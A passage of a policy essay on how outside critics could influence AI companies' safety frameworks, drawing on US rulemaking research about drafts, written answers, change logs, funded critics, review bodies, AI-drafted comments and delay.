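Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. On December 4 White declined to give the committee the full report or the omitted information, calling it highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and described it as a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress use a subpoena, which Anthropic would find harder to refuse than a letter.

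## What would make outside critique influential

Outside critics of AI safety frameworks would probably gain the most influence if companies published drafts and gave reasons for accepting or rejecting specific objections. Companies could do both with little effort, but an unwilling company could still refuse to change anything. An outside body with the power to hold up a revision might force changes, but it would be much harder to set up well. Nearly all the evidence on these measures comes from US rulemaking, because AI companies have hardly tried them.

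### Drafts and written answers

When a company publishes only finished frameworks, criticism arrives after its executives, lawyers and board have agreed on the text. Publishing a draft would let critics object while its writers still expect to change it.

OpenAI could invite early outside critique of the new Preparedness Framework it announced in August. Axios reported that the company was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. When OpenAI first wrote those thresholds, it had to guess what such a model would be like. It now has evidence, and outside security researchers have views on it that would be more useful before the company settles on new wording.

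*Sidelining the Public* (Bernstein, Staszewski and Wagner, 2026) recommends that US agencies involve outsiders early and tell them what information would help most. An AI company could do the same by attaching questions to its draft. Judges require an agency's final rule to stay close to its proposal, and the paper also recommends that they loosen this test. No such test applies to a company, so it can rewrite half its draft if the critics are right. It should then publish the second draft too, or critics will first see the new half when it takes effect.

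Critics also can't tell whether anyone considered their objections, a problem that written answers would address. US courts already require agencies to answer significant comments. The work is probably manageable for a company, because objections tend to cluster. In the rulemakings that Spangher and colleagues studied, a few provisions drew most of the attention, and half of those that received any comments received at most two. A company could group objections by clause and answer each group once. SaferAI has made 65 suggestions to each company it rates. If each answer took two hours, one employee could answer all 65 in a little over three weeks.

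But organizations can also answer critics instead of changing anything, as Love found when agencies cited comments they didn't act on. Bernstein and colleagues mention legal scholar Blake Emerson's proposal that agencies, rather than courts, should judge whether an agency's answers are good enough. AI companies already judge their own answers, and this hasn't made them answer more. Their answers would help only if they contained reasons that outsiders could check.

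### Marked comparisons and contact logs

A company can weaken a framework without many people noticing, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it widened an exception in a footnote and left the change out of its changelog. A marked comparison of the two versions would have shown it. Stelling and colleagues have asked for a log that explains each change.

Explaining the changes to a plan matters as much as marking them, because comparison software such as ConductAtlas can find every altered word without showing whether anyone's duties have changed.

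This is probably the easiest of the remedies, since companies already do part of it. SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes. Anthropic usually gives reasons in the changelog of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it never names a critic there. The company would only have to attach each reason to a clause and say whose objection, if anyone's, prompted the change. For a complete rewrite, where a marked copy is unreadable, it could list every old promise as kept, changed or dropped.

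A log of private contacts would show who else had tried to influence the text of a safety framework, perhaps investors, large customers or government officials. Regulators' logs made it possible to count banks' meetings about the Volcker Rule, but not to tell whether those meetings had influenced the rule.

Logs are also easy to neglect. The White House must disclose the changes its regulatory review office suggests to agencies, but Bernstein and colleagues cite research that found such disclosures "surprisingly rare", and they want the White House to follow its own rules. At a company, a log might also discourage people from speaking frankly, or move conversations to where nobody records them. A safer log would leave out employees who raise concerns and name only outsiders with a financial or political interest, along with the date and the clause they discussed. Even then, the log would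 help researchers more than it would improve the framework.

### Paying critics who have nothing to sell

Reading a long framework closely takes time and expertise, and few people without a commercial interest have both. Carpenter and colleagues found that expertise seemed to explain much of wealthy organizations' success in financial rulemaking, which suggests that paying for expertise would help poorer organizations.

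Holm and Goodwin propose giving the public technical assistance. Judges mostly fault agencies for ignoring technical arguments or the balance between competing interests, so people whose evidence comes from events in their own town have less leverage. An expert could help them turn that experience into an argument the agency has to answer.

Bernstein and colleagues discuss more formal arrangements. Agencies could appoint organizations to speak for people who would otherwise go unheard. The legal scholars Jim Rossi and Kevin Stack suggest choosing these representatives by competition and for terms of several years, so that they don't have to learn the subject from scratch for every rule. Governments could also reimburse public interest groups. Several US states have recently set up programs that pay outside participants in agency proceedings.

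Funding is the obvious problem, because a nonprofit that depends on Anthropic's money has a reason to go easy on Anthropic. METR doesn't take money from AI companies for this reason. A pooled fund would weaken that incentive if all the large developers paid into it and someone else chose the recipients. It would also need protection from its funders, because a fund that companies could cancel every year would be as fragile as the government's expert advisory committees. The second Trump administration has closed such committees over the objections of the agencies they advised, in what is reportedly the largest purge of them in almost 30 years of records.

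Some questions in a framework don't require an expert. Bernstein and colleagues are most hopeful about "mini-publics", balanced groups of ordinary citizens who study an issue, discuss it and advise officials. Such a group could judge how large a chance of catastrophe the public should have to accept, though not whether a model can help make a weapon. Mini-publics are expensive and don't always produce anything new, so a company might convene one every few years rather than for each revision.

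### Replacement text and joint comments

Critics could also draft the clauses they want. A request to make thresholds "measurable" leaves the company to work out how to measure them, which is the hard part. If the critic writes the clause, the company can adopt it, edit it or explain what is wrong with it. Regulated companies have long known the value of proposing specific text. In one case, an official gave the EPA a 300-page document that included a draft regulation.

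Agencies sometimes use commenters' wording, but nobody seems to have compared comments that offer replacement text with equally good ones that don't. Comments with replacement text may succeed because skilled lawyers tend to write them, not because of the format. A more certain advantage is that observers can check whether the replacement text appears in the final version. But the critic needs to know how the clause interacts with the rest of the document, and may spend weeks repairing a clause that the company should have deleted.

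Joint comments address the suspicion that a critic speaks only for itself. Dwidar's research suggests that agencies respond more to coalitions made up of different kinds of organizations. Critics often agree enough to form such a coalition. Spangher and colleagues found that when two people commented on the same issue in the same rulemaking, they agreed 75% of the time.

The most useful ally for critics of AI frameworks may be another AI company, since OpenAI has credited competitors by name but not critics. If a biosecurity group, an insurer and a rival developer all asked OpenAI for the same testing schedule, it would be hard to dismiss them as activists or as competitors. But they would first have to agree on the schedule, and groups usually drop their strongest demand first to reach agreement. For example, people who disagreed about Anthropic's pause pledge might still have signed a joint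 request for wider outside review.

### A body that can send a revision back

A company could adopt all of these practices and still ignore its critics. Agencies take comments seriously partly because a court can send a rule back, but no one outside an AI company can send back its safety framework. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. A modest first step would be to let the Trust return a revision once, with written questions that the company must answer publicly.

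Some companies have supported stronger outside bodies. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments. But both proposals concern evidence about models, and neither would give outsiders power over how a company revises its framework. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help by committing in advance to work with new review organizations, since people are more likely to start one if they expect it to have work.

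Companies would have every reason to lobby a body that could block their frameworks. The White House's regulatory review office, which can hold up agencies' rules, is a warning. Bernstein and colleagues say it has historically made those rules more favorable to industry under presidents of both parties.

The body would also need a standard for judging revisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the field has no stable scientific consensus. It separates problems where the science is unsettled from ones where people agree on what to do but companies haven't done it. A reviewing body could start with the second kind. It might send back a framework that doesn't say who makes a decision, or that drops a promise without giving a reason, without judging the exact thresholds. Even this narrow review would have caught Anthropic's unexplained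 footnote.

Small corrections shouldn't have to wait for a full comment period. US agencies can use direct final rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a rule with a future start date. If even one person objects in time, the agency withdraws the rule and starts an ordinary comment period. Otherwise, the rule takes effect. A company could handle clarifications to its safety plan this way, though someone would have to screen out frivolous objections.

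### One clause through the whole procedure

Anthropic's policy commits the company to collecting internal feedback on draft Risk Reports, then adds: "We will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties with relevant expertise." Because "usually" sets no minimum, the company can skip this step whenever it likes, and it also decides whom to trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive any outside feedback before they approve the report, but the policy doesn't require them to pass it on to the board and the Trust, as it does with internal feedback.

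A critic who noticed this might offer the following replacement:

"Before the CEO and RSO approve a Risk Report, at least two outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic will review it in writing. We will send their reviews to the Board and the Trust, and publish our reasons for rejecting any recommendation."

The critic would add that a reviewer who saw a mistake before approval could have it fixed before anyone relied on it. METR, for example, found a miscounted survey answer in the February 2026 report. The table shows three invented answers that Anthropic might give.

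| Reply to the critic | New text | What Anthropic must now do |
|---|---|---|
| "We value outside feedback and already seek it." | None | Nothing new |
| "We have strengthened our commitment to outside feedback." | "We will seek feedback from trusted external parties wherever practicable." | Nothing that an outsider could check |
| "We agree in part, but two reviews would take too long." | "At least one outside expert will review each report before approval. The Board and the Trust will receive the review." | Get a review every time and pass it on |

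An observer can tell these apart by ignoring the replies at first and checking whether the new text prohibits anything the old text allowed. For example, the current policy allows a report that no outsider has read. The second answer also allows it, as long as Anthropic says that a review wasn't practicable, and only the third rules it out. The second is most likely to fool people, because a marked comparison of the old and new texts would show a change and the reply sounds grateful.

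There is good evidence that the comment influenced the new wording. The idea of sending outside reviews to the board appears in the comment but not in the current text, and according to the third reply, Anthropic partly agreed. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic also published its draft from before the comment arrived, since its own staff might have spotted the same gap.

A company can also show that it listened by giving a specific reason for a refusal. The policy says a Risk Report must describe Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, so Anthropic could reply that two written reviews wouldn't fit into that window. The critic could look up the rule, confirm the problem, and suggest that reviewers start on an earlier draft. A reply like "We value outside feedback" gives the critic no reason to check or answer. Vague replies from agencies also seem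 to mean little. Spangher and colleagues found that commenters' wording entered the rule 53.1% of the time when the agency partly agreed, but 2.5% of the time when it just acknowledged the comment, about the same as when it disagreed.

Even the third answer drops two things: the ban on financial interests, so Anthropic could choose an expert who owns its shares, and the duty to explain rejected recommendations. Someone who recorded only that the critique was taken up would miss both omissions. The last check will be the next Risk Report, which is due within six months and should say who reviewed it. If it doesn't, the critique will have improved one sentence and had no other effect.

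### Comments written by AI

AI could do much of this reading and drafting, and critics with little money have the most to gain from it. The best test so far is a benchmark that Spangher and colleagues built from 558 rulemakings. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a person had made. Most of the others were new points on subjects that people had raised.

It is more worrying that the models rarely objected. Only 5.1% of their claims opposed a proposal, compared with 30.4% of people's. Of GPT-5 mini's claims, 85.9% proposed modifying something, compared with 43.8% of people's. Agencies in the same data added or deleted provisions far more often than they modified them, so the models mostly suggested the kind of change that agencies made least often. A critic who relied on such a model might suggest rewording a clause that Anthropic should remove from its policy.

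Telling a model to write as, for example, a labor union changed the side it took but not the kinds of argument it made. Giving GPT-5 facts drawn from people's comments on other rules helped more, raising its match rate from 18.1% to 24.7%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information more than instructions. That suggests giving a model the old framework, the new one and the company's test results, then asking a narrow question whose answer a person can check in an afternoon, such as which promises in the old version have no counterpart in the new one.

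These percentages are probably out of date. The newest model tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old, and the researchers gave it little time to reason. Today's models are far better at long technical documents, but they may still be too agreeable. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the legal language of a proposed rule leads a model to write like the lawyers and officials in its training data, and nobody has tested whether newer models do the same.

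Better models would also make it easier to flood a company with comments. The tested models already sounded like real commenters, with 65% to 82% of their styles and types of argument matching ones people had used. If a company had to answer every significant objection, someone who wanted to slow it down could produce thousands of plausible ones overnight. The company would then need AI to sort them, as at least seven federal agencies already do. It would probably use its own model, which may be the one the framework is supposed to restrain, so a person should check a sample.

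### Whether consultation causes delay

Companies' strongest objection to more procedure is that AI develops too fast for it. Legal scholars have debated a similar theory, called ossification, for decades. It holds that extra procedure has slowed US rulemaking so much that agencies struggle to make policy.

Two large studies found little support for the ossification thesis. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and reported that the results "largely disconfirm" the thesis. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) measured how long the Interior Department took to turn 2,718 proposals into final rules between 1950 and 1990, and also could not confirm it. A commentary in The Regulatory Review notes that Yackee and Yackee got similar results when they measured from an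 agency's advance notice, though White House review did seem to slow rules that were already delayed for other reasons.

Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that this was the wrong test, because a study of thousands of mostly ordinary rules can easily miss serious delay in the few high-stakes rules the theory is about. He wrote that every study of economically significant rules had found strong evidence that the process took many years and a large share of an agency's resources.

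Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that major federal rules took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the EPA, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Rules with an advance notice took more than four years, but agencies may use advance notices mainly for rules that would have been slow anyway.

Johnson found in *Ossification's Demise* that the EPA generally finished its rules within one and a half to two years, and that those with the strictest procedures took little longer. That seems to support the Yackees, but the study didn't measure the time before a rule was proposed, which averaged almost four years for the air-toxics rules that Wagner and colleagues studied. Johnson also found that opponents had challenged 75% of the EPA's economically significant rules. That gives the agency a reason to avoid making such rules at all, and averages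 of how long rules take don't include rules that were never proposed.

A comment period would probably delay routine changes only a little, but it may delay important ones more, and those are the changes critics most want a say in. Still, much of the delay at federal agencies comes from lawsuits and White House review, and a company wouldn't face either just because it had published a draft.

After version 3.0, Anthropic published four more versions at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. A 30-day comment period would have required it to combine some of those revisions or start them earlier. That seems tolerable, since nothing in the changelog suggests that any of them was urgent.

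A delay also does less harm when the old framework stays in force. A framework sets a minimum, so a company can do more without changing it first, as OpenAI did when it increased its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. A comment period mainly delays permission to do less. A sensible rule would let stricter commitments take effect at once, with comments afterwards, and make weaker ones wait. But companies and critics often disagree about whether a change is stricter or weaker. Anthropic said that its April change to the AI research threshold better reflected its underlying intent, while a critic could say it raised the threshold and so weakened the commitment. A seriously disputed change should probably wait, unless the company can point to an emergency.

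### Empty answers, vaguer promises and secrets

More procedure could also make companies worse at what they already do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, warns that people who think a requirement is unreasonable will try hard to meet its letter rather than its spirit. If companies had to answer critics, they could easily do the same by having a lawyer write 65 paragraphs that commit them to nothing. Answering fewer objections would help. A company could publish full answers to the ten that would change its conduct most, and let an outsider choose some of them so that it couldn't leave out the awkward ones.

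Karnofsky also gives the best evidence that criticism can make companies less ambitious. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy in 2023 if he had thought about future changes the way many critics do. A company that expects an outcry whenever it loosens a promise has good reason to promise less at the start. The law adds to this pressure. As the law firm ZwillGen points out, SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It is hard to make a false statement about following a vague framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill didn't prescribe any particular standards for companies' plans, so a vague plan might well comply.

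Karnofsky thinks that vague policies can work well, and that rigid ones can tie a company to measures that turn out not to help. But his account includes a case where vagueness caused trouble. Some people thought Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was supposed to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model's weights, while others thought it required less, and meeting those two standards would take very different engineering work. A critic who had asked early on which insiders the standard covered would have helped the company.

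Companies would feel less pressure to keep their plans vague if critics treated a well-explained retreat from a commitment differently from a quiet one. Karnofsky asks people to judge each change on its merits rather than assume that every change is bad. That is fair if the company publishes enough for them to judge, which is another argument for publishing drafts and reasons.

Security is the best reason to keep some things private. A draft that names the attackers a company doesn't plan to defend against could help those attackers. Usually, though, the company publishes the same information in the final framework a few weeks later, as Anthropic did when it excluded sophisticated insiders. A company's answers to critics carry more risk than the draft. To show that an objection about stolen weights is wrong, a company might have to describe the control that would stop the thief. It could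 give that answer privately to a reviewer it already trusts with confidential material, such as one of the assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and say publicly that it had done so. The critic wouldn't learn the details, but the reviewer could say whether the answer was adequate.
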